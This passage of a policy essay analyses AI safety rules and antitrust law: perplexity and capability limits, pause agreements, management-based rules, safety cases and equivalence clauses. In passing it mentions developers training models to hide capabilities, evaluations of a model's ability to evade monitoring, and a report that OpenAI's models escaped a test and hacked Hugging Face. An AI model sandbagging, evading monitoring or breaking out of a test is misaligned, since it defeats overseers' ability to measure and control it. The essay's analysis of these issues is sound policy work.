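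Developers could also manipulate the score. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The model would pass any limit and stay almost as useful. An auditor would notice that trick, but might find it harder to judge a developer that changed how it split text into pieces or trained its model to predict several pieces at once. Larsen and colleagues would want competent auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities.

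Even if the score is honest, there is no obvious place to set the limit. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* points out that researchers understand how pretraining performance improves with scale much better than they can predict what a model will be able to do. Nobody knows at what loss a model becomes able to help with a biological weapon. The companies would therefore have to negotiate the limit, and each would know which of its planned models a proposed limit would allow.

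The size of a pretraining run and the computing power used in training are also weak guides to a model's capability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that many governments were writing AI rules on the assumption that larger pretraining runs produce more capable models, while developers were turning to other methods. Faisal reports that Anthropic disclosed using fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

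Kaplan would measure a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies. A score for the finished model would treat the two training methods more equally than loss does. But the score would still depend on the choice of benchmarks, and a developer could train its model to hide its capabilities. Larsen and colleagues still support perplexity limits as a start if a reasonable third party enforces them, because they think companies could correct the faults over time. The enforcer matters as much for competition as the metric does, but Pachocki did not name an enforcer.

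### A floor on safety and a ceiling on capability

A floor on safety sets the worst result a product may have, such as one harmful answer in a hundred, and developers can compete to do better, for example by offering one in a thousand. A ceiling on capability limits how good a product anyone may sell. If four companies agree to stop at a capability score of 150, a company with a model at 149 loses little, while a challenger about to release one at 160 has to hold it back. Customers lose the better model and whatever price cut the company with the older model would have made to keep them.

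Expressing the ceiling as a test score doesn't change that. Competitors who agreed to keep a price index at or above 100 would still be fixing prices, however carefully they calculated the index.

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), legal researcher Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that uses tests in this way. When a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer stops work on it and others stop work on similar models. They resume after someone has investigated the danger and the model meets defined safety thresholds. Felstead warns that a formal agreement of this kind could be illegal *per se* as a limit on output. The promises, notifications and penalties that would make it effective would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

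Test errors do more damage when one model's failure forces every developer to pause. Suppose four developers each submit a similar model with a true rate of harmful answers of 0.8%, and all must pause if any model exceeds the 1% limit in a test of 1,000 prompts. Every model complies, but there is about a 56% chance that at least one will fail the test and all four developers will have to pause. If each developer had to pause only its own model, a single false failure would leave customers with three other suppliers.

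Felstead considers it more defensible for each developer to sign a separate contract with a common auditor, although one firm's failure would still reduce another's output. A court might also treat pauses triggered by a test more leniently than an ordinary limit on output, because the possible victims include people who never bought the product. But *Professional Engineers* makes it risky to argue that competition itself is too dangerous. If Congress required developers to stop at a stated capability threshold, most of the antitrust problem would disappear.

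On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California, seeking to represent paid subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of agreeing to develop AI more slowly than competition would have required, which they say makes subscriptions less valuable.

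According to the complaint, most of the coordination took place in public on 12 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for companies to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each responded favourably the same day. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. This concession is sensible because antitrust law generally protects such lobbying.

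The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment the day after the filing. Amodei had earlier asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, which suggests that Anthropic saw a legal risk. Altman, however, had said that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption before starting work.

The plaintiffs' first difficulty is showing that there was an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest one, and that similar behaviour by competitors alone is not enough. Four executives can support the same idea without promising one another anything. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they could point to an agreed date, capability limit or way of checking compliance.

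A shared perplexity limit would supply that kind of detail. Kaplan writes that under Pachocki's proposal, companies could "individually" use the measure and each adopt common limits. Separate decisions would be safer legally, but the word "individually" wouldn't help if the companies had privately agreed on the number first. Faisal also reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November over concerns about AI improving itself. A company may lawfully make that decision alone. But if there were other evidence of a pact, a plaintiff could argue that the delay was part of carrying it out.

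## What do current AI safety rules require, and whom does that favour?

Most current AI safety rules require developers to write a plan for managing risk and then follow it. They rarely specify how safe a model must be, and they prescribe few techniques. A developer can therefore usually keep its own methods, but it has to document them and may have to persuade a regulator, an auditor or a customer that they are good enough.

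### What the rules say

The most detailed text is the safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), which covers the most capable models sold in the European Union. Signing is voluntary, and developers use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, although Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Commission's AI Office was due to start enforcing the act's rules for these models on August 2, 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

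Developers who follow the code divide each serious risk into tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and explain which risks they will accept. The tiers must be measurable, but each developer decides where they begin. The drafters had considered more measures shared by all developers, but Lexis+ (2025), a legal information service, reports that the third draft removed key performance indicators and gave developers more freedom in how they achieved the code's safety aims.

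Developers can also choose their safeguards. The code lists training-data filters, output filters, refusal training and gradual release only as examples. A developer that relies on refusal training could therefore comply without an output filter, as long as its safeguards were "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". That requirement describes a result, as a performance standard does, but sets no numerical threshold.

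The rules on protecting a model's parameters from theft are closer to a design standard, because they list techniques such as multi-factor authentication, encryption and background checks on staff. As under an equivalence clause, a developer can replace a listed technique with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in a report to the AI Office.

The security rules also come close to setting a numerical target. Developers must aim to protect their models from outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The code doesn't prescribe a common test of whether developers have met this target.

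AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank report, describes US state laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it applies.

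New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, went further than California's law. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which was a performance standard of a sort, though as vague as the New Zealand building code's "adequate resistance" to water. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped the ban and brought the act closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

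ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, applies to organisations of any size that develop or use AI. It requires them to assess their AI risks, choose controls, audit themselves and correct problems. An organisation can leave out a control on the standard's list if it explains why. A certificate therefore shows that a company has a working process, but is little evidence of how any one of its models behaves.

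Companies' own safety frameworks are similar. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counts 13 organisations that had published one by October 2025. OpenAI's April 2025 version requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches "High" capability, for example if it could give novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI describes that threshold in words and judges for itself when a model has crossed it.

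AILuminate is a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, tests a model on thousands of hidden prompts in 12 hazard categories and gives it one of five grades. To earn the top grade, a model must give unsafe answers to fewer than 0.1% of the prompts.

| Rule | What it requires | Kind of rule | Numerical limit on harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, risk tiers | Define tiers that "are measurable" | Management-based | No, the developer sets the tiers |
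| EU code, safeguards | Use safety mitigations "that are appropriate" | Management-based, with a performance aim | No |
| EU code, security | Encrypt parameters "with at least 256-bit security", or achieve the same objective another way | Design, with an equivalence clause | No, the number describes the encryption |
| California's SB 53 | "Write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework | Management-based | No |
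| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Management-based | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Run a documented system for managing AI risk | Management-based | No |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Add safeguards when a model reaches "High" capability | Management-based | No, the threshold is in words |
| AILuminate 1.0 | For the top grade, give unsafe answers to fewer than 0.1% of prompts | Performance | Yes, but only to earn a grade |

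Six of the eight are mainly management-based. The only numerical limit on harmful answers comes from a voluntary benchmark, and the only prescribed techniques concern security. Prescribing security techniques probably excludes fewer firms than prescribing safeguards would, because many suppliers sell encryption and authentication. More specialised requirements, such as hardware that protects parameters while a model is running, could cost a small developer more.

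The other numbers in the EU code concern how to carry out an assessment. For example, a developer must give the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. It can meet this requirement even if it reports that its model failed.

### Who has to comply

Some AI laws also use thresholds for computing power or revenue to determine who is covered. These thresholds don't set how safe a model must be. Developers may sell a model that used far more computing power than the threshold, as long as they carry out the duties that apply above it.

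In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations counts as posing "systemic risk" and falls under the strictest rules for general-purpose models. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers with less revenue that exceed the computing threshold must still publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents.

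A common estimate of the calculations needed for pretraining is

6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text and D is the number of pieces in its training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion pieces of text needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which puts it above the EU's limit but well below California's. With ten times as many parameters and the same text, it would exceed both.

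Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Reaching the EU's limit would cost about $14 million, and reaching California's about $140 million. If the price of computing halved every two years, then four years from now a $3.5 million project could reach the EU's limit. A fixed computing limit therefore covers more small developers over time, unless lawmakers raise it.

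A computing limit can also miss capable models from large developers. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below California's limit. A developer that finds a more efficient training method may avoid duties that apply to a less efficient competitor with an equally dangerous model.

A revenue limit protects small developers more directly, but revenue is also a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no revenue would avoid SB 53's heaviest duties even if its model were as capable as OpenAI's. The limit is less likely to discourage growth, because if the extra duties cost $5 million a year, a developer that had just passed $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of that revenue on them.

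### The case for management-based rules

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for one fixed set of technical rules. AI tools that steer cars, recommend videos and sort job applications can cause harm in different ways. Regulators also know less about each tool than its developer does. Uniform performance tests don't solve the problem, because outsiders can't monitor every harmful result.

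A simple prescriptive rule, such as a ban on using race in an algorithm, can fail. The algorithm may still discriminate by using postal codes closely related to race, and the ban might stop developers from using racial data to find the problem. A management-based rule could instead require the developer to look for discrimination from any source, correct it and keep checking.

Coglianese and Crum argue for making management-based rules the foundation of AI regulation and adding narrower rules where regulators understand a problem well. For example, they think an AI-assisted braking system could reasonably have to pass the same test as any other brakes, and a law could require a chatbot to mention a crisis hotline when a user asks how to harm themselves.

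*Management-Based Regulation* recommends requiring plans where firms differ greatly and results are hard to observe, and its examples include a chemical-safety rule that covers more than 25,000 American workplaces. The variety among firms is a stronger argument for this approach across AI as a whole than for the most capable general-purpose models, which only a few companies develop. A regulator with a dozen AI developers to supervise could study each one closely and write more specific requirements. Results would still be hard to measure, however, and that is probably the better reason to require plans.

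### What planning rules achieved for food and pollution

American food-safety rules let food processors choose most of their own safety limits, much like an AI developer that sets its own capability thresholds. In the late 1990s, regulators began to require meat, poultry and fish processors to use a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A processor must identify what could contaminate its food, find the steps where it can control each hazard, and set a limit for each step. It must then monitor those limits and record what it does when it exceeds one.

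*Management-Based Regulation* reports that Salmonella contamination fell by about 10% to 60% after the change, depending on the type of meat or poultry. Illness from seven kinds of bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. But these before-and-after comparisons don't separate the effect of the planning rules from that of other changes.

Many processors improved their results without fully complying. In 2000 and 2001, the US Department of Agriculture examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations at 44. At 42, the hazard analysis was incomplete. Three years after the fish rules took effect, most processors still had plans that violated the rules.

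Inspectors struggled too. The Food and Drug Administration could visit each fish processor only once a year and usually checked a single product line. About half the time, that line wasn't running, so inspectors could review only the paperwork. The Department of Agriculture had staff at every meat plant, but many could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the department's two largest inspection offices expected reviewing all the plans to take up to five more years.

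A dishonest or careless firm can take advantage of this. It knows its own hazards best, so it also knows which ones an inspector is likely to miss, and it has little reason to write down a danger that would be expensive to fix. An AI developer could likewise publish a careful plan for managing biological weapons risks and leave out an unusual weakness that only its engineers had seen.

The evidence from pollution planning is somewhat stronger. Massachusetts required companies to plan how they would use fewer toxic chemicals, and toxic emissions there fell by 87% between 1990 and 1999, but many other New England states without comparable programmes also saw better-than-average declines. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared about 31,000 American manufacturing plants in states with and without planning laws, and found that plants in the 14 states with such laws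 reduced their toxic releases by more.

Coglianese and Crum cite Bennear's work and a 2017 study by Minor and Parrett, which found that foodborne illness fell after planning rules for juice took effect. Together with the meat data, these results suggest that planning rules can reduce harm even when many firms comply poorly. In all these cases, researchers could count bacteria, illnesses or pounds of chemicals, but they can't yet measure most of the catastrophic risk that an AI plan is supposed to reduce. A bad AI plan could therefore go unnoticed for longer.

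None of these results shows how many small firms closed because of planning rules. The Department of Agriculture clearly expected small plants to need more time, since it gave the largest meat and poultry plants until January 1998, most smaller ones until January 1999, and the smallest, including those with fewer than ten employees, until January 2000. Lawmakers could stagger AI safety deadlines in the same way, but two extra years would be a long exemption for a small developer with a highly capable model.

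### How plans and paperwork affect competition

Management-based rules let a newcomer use a safety method that its competitors don't like, but complying may still slow the newcomer down. The EU code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under the code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations. At 20 days per risk, a large developer with four teams could assess all four in about four weeks, while a small developer with one team would need about 16 weeks to assess them in turn.

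The code lets small companies give less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for support with outside evaluations. This reduces paperwork and may reduce costs, but it doesn't give them a general exemption from the evaluations.

Rules about how developers organise themselves internally can also favour large companies. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that the system works. A company with thousands of employees can give each responsibility to a different department, but in a company of ten, the engineers may end up checking their own work. The report's detailed checklist makes the duty clearer, but reviewers could come to readily accept only the arrangement it describes.

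The code's provision for "safe reference models" also favours established developers. A developer may do less for a new model, such as skipping outside evaluations for the risk in question, if it can show that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been assessed or that was on the market before the code was published in July 2025. The developer must know the reference model well, and is presumed to if the model is its own. A newcomer has no earlier model of its own and would need extensive information about someone else's. The provision avoids unnecessary testing, but mostly for companies already in the market.

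Large developers also influence what counts as good practice. The code often requires methods that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. A developer can use a less advanced method only if it conclusively rules out the risk. Suppose a leading company develops a better way to uncover hidden capabilities that needs $5 million of computing power. Smaller signatories might have to match it, even though no rule or committee prescribed the method.

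SB 53 creates a milder version of the same pressure by requiring large developers to describe how they incorporate industry-consensus best practices. Free templates can add to this pressure. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a sample safety framework based mainly on the EU code and partly on common elements of companies' existing policies. A small developer could save weeks of legal work by adapting it. But if most developers copy the same document, reviewers may become suspicious of any other approach.

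The Food and Drug Administration published guidance for food processors on how to write an acceptable plan, and a processor that used other controls had to prove scientifically that they were adequate. Like other non-binding codes, such guidance can become something close to a design standard.

Reviewers' discretion doesn't always favour large companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A regulator with limited staff has good reason to start with the companies whose models have the most users. But a large company can assign lawyers to answer the regulator's questions, while a small one may have to take engineers off their work.

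Large developers sometimes ask for stricter rules themselves. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after its own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had originally opposed the law. Salop and Scheffman's theory would make an antitrust lawyer suspicious of such a request, but stricter duties for large developers would mostly raise costs for OpenAI and its biggest competitors rather than for start-ups, because SB 53's heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in revenue.

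That could change if lawmakers lowered the revenue limit or if customers began to demand the same documents from every supplier. California's choices may also spread. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that the way the state implements its law matters for AI policy across the United States and abroad.

### Safety cases

A safety case gives a developer more room to explain an unusual method than a checklist does. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough", and the scope specifies the model and uses covered. The argument gives the reasons the model meets the objective, and the evidence supports each step of the argument.

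The burden of showing that a model is safe grows with the danger the model poses, rather than with the size of the company. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model won't help a novice make a biological weapon. If the model is weak, the developer can simply show that novices who use it do no better than novices with a search engine. If the model is more capable, the developer would have to argue that its safeguards prevent such help, and support that claim by testing the safeguards against attacks, monitoring the model after release and planning how to fix failures.

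The EU code requires a developer to give the AI Office a detailed justification for why a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it, and to describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If a developer uses data filtering while every other company uses output filters, the AI Office can still judge it on the evidence that developer provides.

The disadvantage of safety cases is that reviewers have no fixed set of correct answers to check them against. An expert may find an argument more convincing because earlier cases used it. Large developers can also pay specialists to write several hundred polished pages, in which a busy reviewer may miss a weak argument. Regulators could limit this advantage by publishing short examples of successful cases that use different methods, and by giving written reasons whenever they reject a case.

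### Principles, private regulators and private standards

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin with broad principles, such as a duty to develop AI safely, and closely supervise how companies follow them. Regulators would probably add more specific rules as they learn which practices work. The paper assumes that the risks are still poorly understood and that developers are best placed to improve safety methods.

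Setting principles first and technical rules later makes sense when knowledge is changing quickly, because reinterpreting a bad principle is easier than repealing a bad technical rule. But regulators would learn mainly from the companies they supervised first, so the later rules would probably reflect those companies' methods. Regulators could reduce this bias by testing alternatives from smaller developers before turning any practice into a rule.

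In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that a government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators. Each AI developer would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better ways to achieve those outcomes. One might specialise in open-weight models and another in medical AI, so a developer with an unusual product would have a better chance of finding a regulator that understood it.

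The government would still need to measure outcomes to know whether a private regulator was doing its job. Without reliable measurements, private regulators might compete by being lenient, as New Zealand's private building certifiers had reason to do. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market, although that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

California has taken a smaller step towards private oversight. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office called the laws the country's first standards for independent audits and assessments of AI. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) confirm in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed bills on independent audits by mid-September. Good audit standards could help a little-known developer prove its claims to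 customers, but a shortage of qualified auditors would favour companies that could book and pay for them early.

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) recommends relying mainly on voluntary standards that companies, researchers and other groups write together. Mueller and Yoo call this a "second-best" approach because no real institution can be expert, quick, cheap to run and fully accountable to the public all at once. They argue that private standards outperform traditional regulation on expertise, speed and reach across borders. Competing standards could also coexist, letting companies learn which practices work.

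That last advantage matters most for newcomers. If there were two respected standards, a developer excluded by one could follow the other. But customers often settle on a single standard because comparing several takes time. Mueller and Yoo point out that one company's product can become a standard simply through wide use, as Nvidia's CUDA software did for programming AI chips. They acknowledge the danger of industry capture but think careful design and government support can manage it. That design would have to include more than open membership, as the packed meeting in *Allied Tube* shows.

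### When companies compare their risks with a competitor's

Some companies' frameworks make their duties depend on what other developers do. Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to the risk their model adds beyond what competitors' models already create. This could let a company weaken its safeguards after a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

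OpenAI's 2025 framework let the company relax its safeguards in response to another developer only if it concluded that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announced the change publicly, and remained more protective than that developer. Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed a similar change and committed the company to calling for US regulation if it made one. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new policy that separates the safeguards it will adopt whatever others do from those it recommends for the whole industry.

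The reasoning is easiest to accept for deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can already get the same help from another model, a strict filter on OpenAI's model may prevent little harm while annoying legitimate customers. It also seems unfair to make a careful company lose sales to a careless one when this makes no one safer.

For accidents, the number of users matters. Suppose a small developer's model handles a million conversations a day and gives dangerous health advice in one of every 1,000. A large developer's model handles 100 million and gives such advice in one of every 10,000. Together they give dangerous advice 11,000 times a day. If the large developer relaxes its safeguards to match the small one's, the total rises to 101,000, even though its model is then no more dangerous per conversation than the small developer's.

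A company may also misjudge its competitor. To judge correctly, it would have to know how capable the other model is, whether its safeguards are weaker, and how much extra risk a change would create. Anthropic couldn't determine for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a capability threshold when it released the model with stronger protections. A competitor's model is harder to judge because some safeguards are secret and different methods can work equally well.

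Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If each of ten companies in turn accepts 5% more risk than the one before, the tenth accepts about 63% more than the company that set the original level. Williams and colleagues contrast this with a principle in European transport regulation, under which a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Both approaches compare a product with its competitors, but the transport rule uses the comparison to prevent safety from getting worse.

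A competitor-based comparison most benefits companies that release their models later. The first company to reach a dangerous capability has to pay for strong safeguards, while a follower can point to models already on the market to justify weaker ones. This may help competition by letting small developers catch up. It can also let a large company cut costs when a small competitor has weak safeguards, and the large company can better afford the tests needed to justify weakening its own. A developer that has built its business on unusually strong safeguards may gain customers' trust, but it has to compete against companies with lower costs.

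Under the EU code, a developer doesn't have to follow the security rules for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. Stealing the weaker model would give a thief little that wasn't already available. Because recent open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months on the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, some closed models might qualify for the exemption fairly soon after release. A company that publishes a strong open-weight model can therefore lower its competitors' security costs, including those of small developers.

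AILuminate also grades models relative to other models, except at the top grade. In version 1.0, "Good" means giving between half and one and a half times as many unsafe answers as a reference system based on existing open-weight models. A model that gives unsafe answers to 2.5% of prompts earns a "Good" if the reference system's rate is 2%. If MLCommons later adopts a reference system with a rate of 1%, the same model drops to "Fair". Relative grading encourages developers to improve their models, but a small developer could lose a contract without having changed its model.

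A risk threshold with a fixed baseline doesn't move when a competitor releases a new model. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for biological risk, for instance, compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021. Early and late developers face the same test under such a threshold, but the late developer may have to pay for safeguards against help that people can already get elsewhere.

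## How would four versions of one AI safety standard fare under antitrust law?

Suppose several leading AI developers set up a private standards body, the Council, whose members sell 80% of the AI models that large organisations buy. Banks, hospitals and government departments won't buy a model without the Council's approval. The Council wants models to resist requests for help with biological weapons, and its committee is choosing between four versions of a clause requiring this. The example uses existing antitrust law, but the Council, the developers and the costs are invented.

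| Version | Text of the clause |
|---|---|
| A | Developers must screen every request and answer with the filter described in Annex 1. They must not publish a model's parameters. |
| B | Accredited testers may succeed in getting useful help with a biological weapon in no more than 1 in 1,000 attempts. They may use any method available to the model's users. |
| C | Developers must document how their model could help someone make a biological weapon, choose and test safeguards, correct failures, and keep records for a yearly audit. |
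| D | Developers must pass the test in version B, or use the filter in Annex 1 and keep the parameters private, or satisfy an independent panel that another method protects as well. The panel must decide within 60 days and give reasons. Reviewers with no ties to competitors must decide any appeal within 30 days. The filter's listing expires after 18 months unless the Council renews it. |

Version A is a design standard, B is a performance standard, and C is a management-based rule. Version D adds a ready-made method and an equivalence clause to B's test.

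### What three developers would have to do

The large developer earns $20 billion a year, keeps its parameters private and already uses the filter in Annex 1. The small closed developer earns $100 million, including $10 million in profit, and relies on refusal training. The open-weight developer earns $60 million from hosting and support, and has removed dangerous biology from its training data.

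| Version | Large closed developer | Small closed developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passes for $100,000 by showing an inspector its filter | Can pass for $5.1 million by installing the filter | Can't pass without giving up open weights |
| B | Probably passes, for $2 million in testing | Passes for $2 million if its refusal training holds up | Uncertain, at $3 million because testers also retrain the model |
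| C | Passes for $3 million with plans and records for several models | Passes for $750,000 with a plan, test records and an audit | Passes for $750,000 if its plan covers misuse after release |
| D | Passes for $100,000 by showing its filter | Passes for $2 million by the test, or perhaps $1 million through the panel | Uncertain, at $3 million by the test or somewhat less through the panel |

Complying with Version A would take about half of the small closed developer's profit in the first year. The developer would spend $3 million installing the filter, $2 million on extra computing and $100,000 on the inspection. The open-weight developer could run the filter on its own hosting service, but it would still break the rule against publishing parameters.

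Version B is harder for the open-weight developer because testers may train its model further, as anyone who downloads it could. This difference reflects the risk and doesn't single out a business model. Whether the developer would pass is hard to predict, because O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found filtering training data promising but not yet a full substitute for keeping weights closed. The Council could reduce the cost for both small developers by sharing its members' computers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists such sharing among the ways AI companies could cooperate, partly because it would support smaller ones.

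All three developers can comply with version C. But like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, approval under version C provides little evidence of how a model behaves.

Version D has the less obvious drawback of giving the large closed developer a cost advantage over the other closed developer. Under B, they each pay $2 million, but under D the large one pays $100,000 because the Council listed the method it already uses. Listing a second method would narrow the gap.

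### Equivalence clauses for aeroplanes and buildings

US rules for small aeroplanes have worked somewhat like version D since the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rewrote them in December 2016. The new rules state broad safety requirements, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Accepted means of compliance* (2024) requires a manufacturer to meet them using a method the FAA has accepted. That method can be a private consensus standard or the manufacturer's own proposal.

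An ASTM committee drafts most of the ready-made methods, and the FAA corrects them before accepting them. In *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), for example, the FAA replaced some of ASTM's wording on how electrical systems must cope with lightning. An AI standards body could give an outside reviewer the same power over its list of techniques. Montgomery and colleagues say a key benefit of the FAA's approach is that accepted methods can change with technology.

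The FAA published the first ready-made methods on 11 May 2018, more than 16 months after the rule, according to the aviation news service AIN (2018). A second set, with 35 new and revised standards, followed in September 2020, according to AIN (2020). In the meantime, the FAA's *AC 23.2010-1* (2017) let manufacturers comply by following the old rules. This interim route suited makers of conventional aeroplanes, because the FAA had written the old rules with such aeroplanes in mind.

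Makers of unusual aircraft still face an extra step. The FAA's 2026 list is for traditional aeroplanes and "not for novel designs", and the agency decides separately how aeroplanes with electric propulsion can comply. In *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025), the FAA warned that makers of unmanned or vertical take-off aeroplanes might have to propose their own methods. The regulation sets no deadline for the FAA to answer such proposals. This is good evidence that an equivalence clause can favour familiar designs, although it doesn't show how many firms the extra step deters.

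Under building codes, officials compare a new product directly with the prescribed one. The International Building Code's *Alternative materials* clause (2015) requires a local official to approve another material or method if it fits the code's intent and is "not less than the equivalent" of the prescribed one in qualities such as strength, fire resistance and durability. An AI standard would also have to specify which qualities to compare, since a method might block more harmful requests than the filter but also refuse more legitimate ones.

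Proving equivalence is harder when no recognised test exists. In that case, according to WABO's *2024 IBC Update*, training slides from Washington State's association of building officials, the official must approve the test procedure, and the tester must be acceptable to the official. An official has little to gain from approving an unfamiliar product, as New Zealand's councils found after the leaking houses. One official's approval doesn't bind another, so a manufacturer may have to prove equivalence again in the next town.

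A clause of this kind can still let an industry build things the drafters did not anticipate. Shopping malls were an "alternative design" until 1982, according to training slides from the Montana Department of Labor and Industry. The first fully enclosed American mall opened in 1956, so developers had been building malls for about 26 years before codes treated them as ordinary. The International Code Council, which publishes the model building code, now updates it every three years to take in new methods. Version D has a review date for the same reason, set at 18 months because AI methods change faster.

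### How an equivalence clause can fail

Delay may cost a developer more than producing the evidence. Suppose half of the small closed developer's revenue, or $50 million a year, comes from customers that require the Council's approval. If it can't sell its new model to them during a 60-day review and a 30-day appeal, it loses about $12 million in sales. If the review took as long as the FAA took to accept its first set of methods, it would lose about $67 million. An equivalence clause without a deadline might therefore be useless to this developer even if the panel charged nothing.

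The Council also has to decide what happens when the panel misses its deadline. Approving the model automatically would be reckless when the danger is a biological weapon. A safer rule would send the case straight to the appeal reviewers and refund the developer's fee, which would give the Council a reason to employ enough reviewers.

The panel can also defeat the clause by demanding too much proof. Suppose the listed filter lets through one harmful answer in 1,000 attempts and the small developer's refusal training is exactly as good. If the panel wants 95% confidence that refusal training is no worse than the filter, the developer has only about a 5% chance of passing, however many attempts the testers make. The panel therefore has to accept some margin. If it wanted 95% confidence that the rate was below two in 1,000, testers could make 10,000 attempts and allow up to 12 harmful answers.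 The developer's method would then pass about 79% of the time, but the panel could sometimes approve a method that lets through nearly twice as many harmful answers as the filter.

### Would the standard harm competition?

The basic legal test is settled, but no court has applied it to an AI safety standard, so the predictions about the Council are inferences. A developer suing the Council could use the clause to prove that the Council's members had made an agreement, as the Sherman Act requires. The subscribers suing over an alleged slowdown have less evidence of an agreement because, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), they built their complaint from the companies' public statements.

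A court would probably apply the rule of reason to all four versions, unless the members also agreed to boycott anyone who ignored the standard. The most detailed recent guide is the Ninth Circuit's *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc.* (2023), which binds federal trial courts in California and eight other western states. Epic, a video game company, lost its Sherman Act claims against Apple's rules requiring iPhone users to get their apps from Apple's store and pay for digital purchases inside apps through Apple's system.

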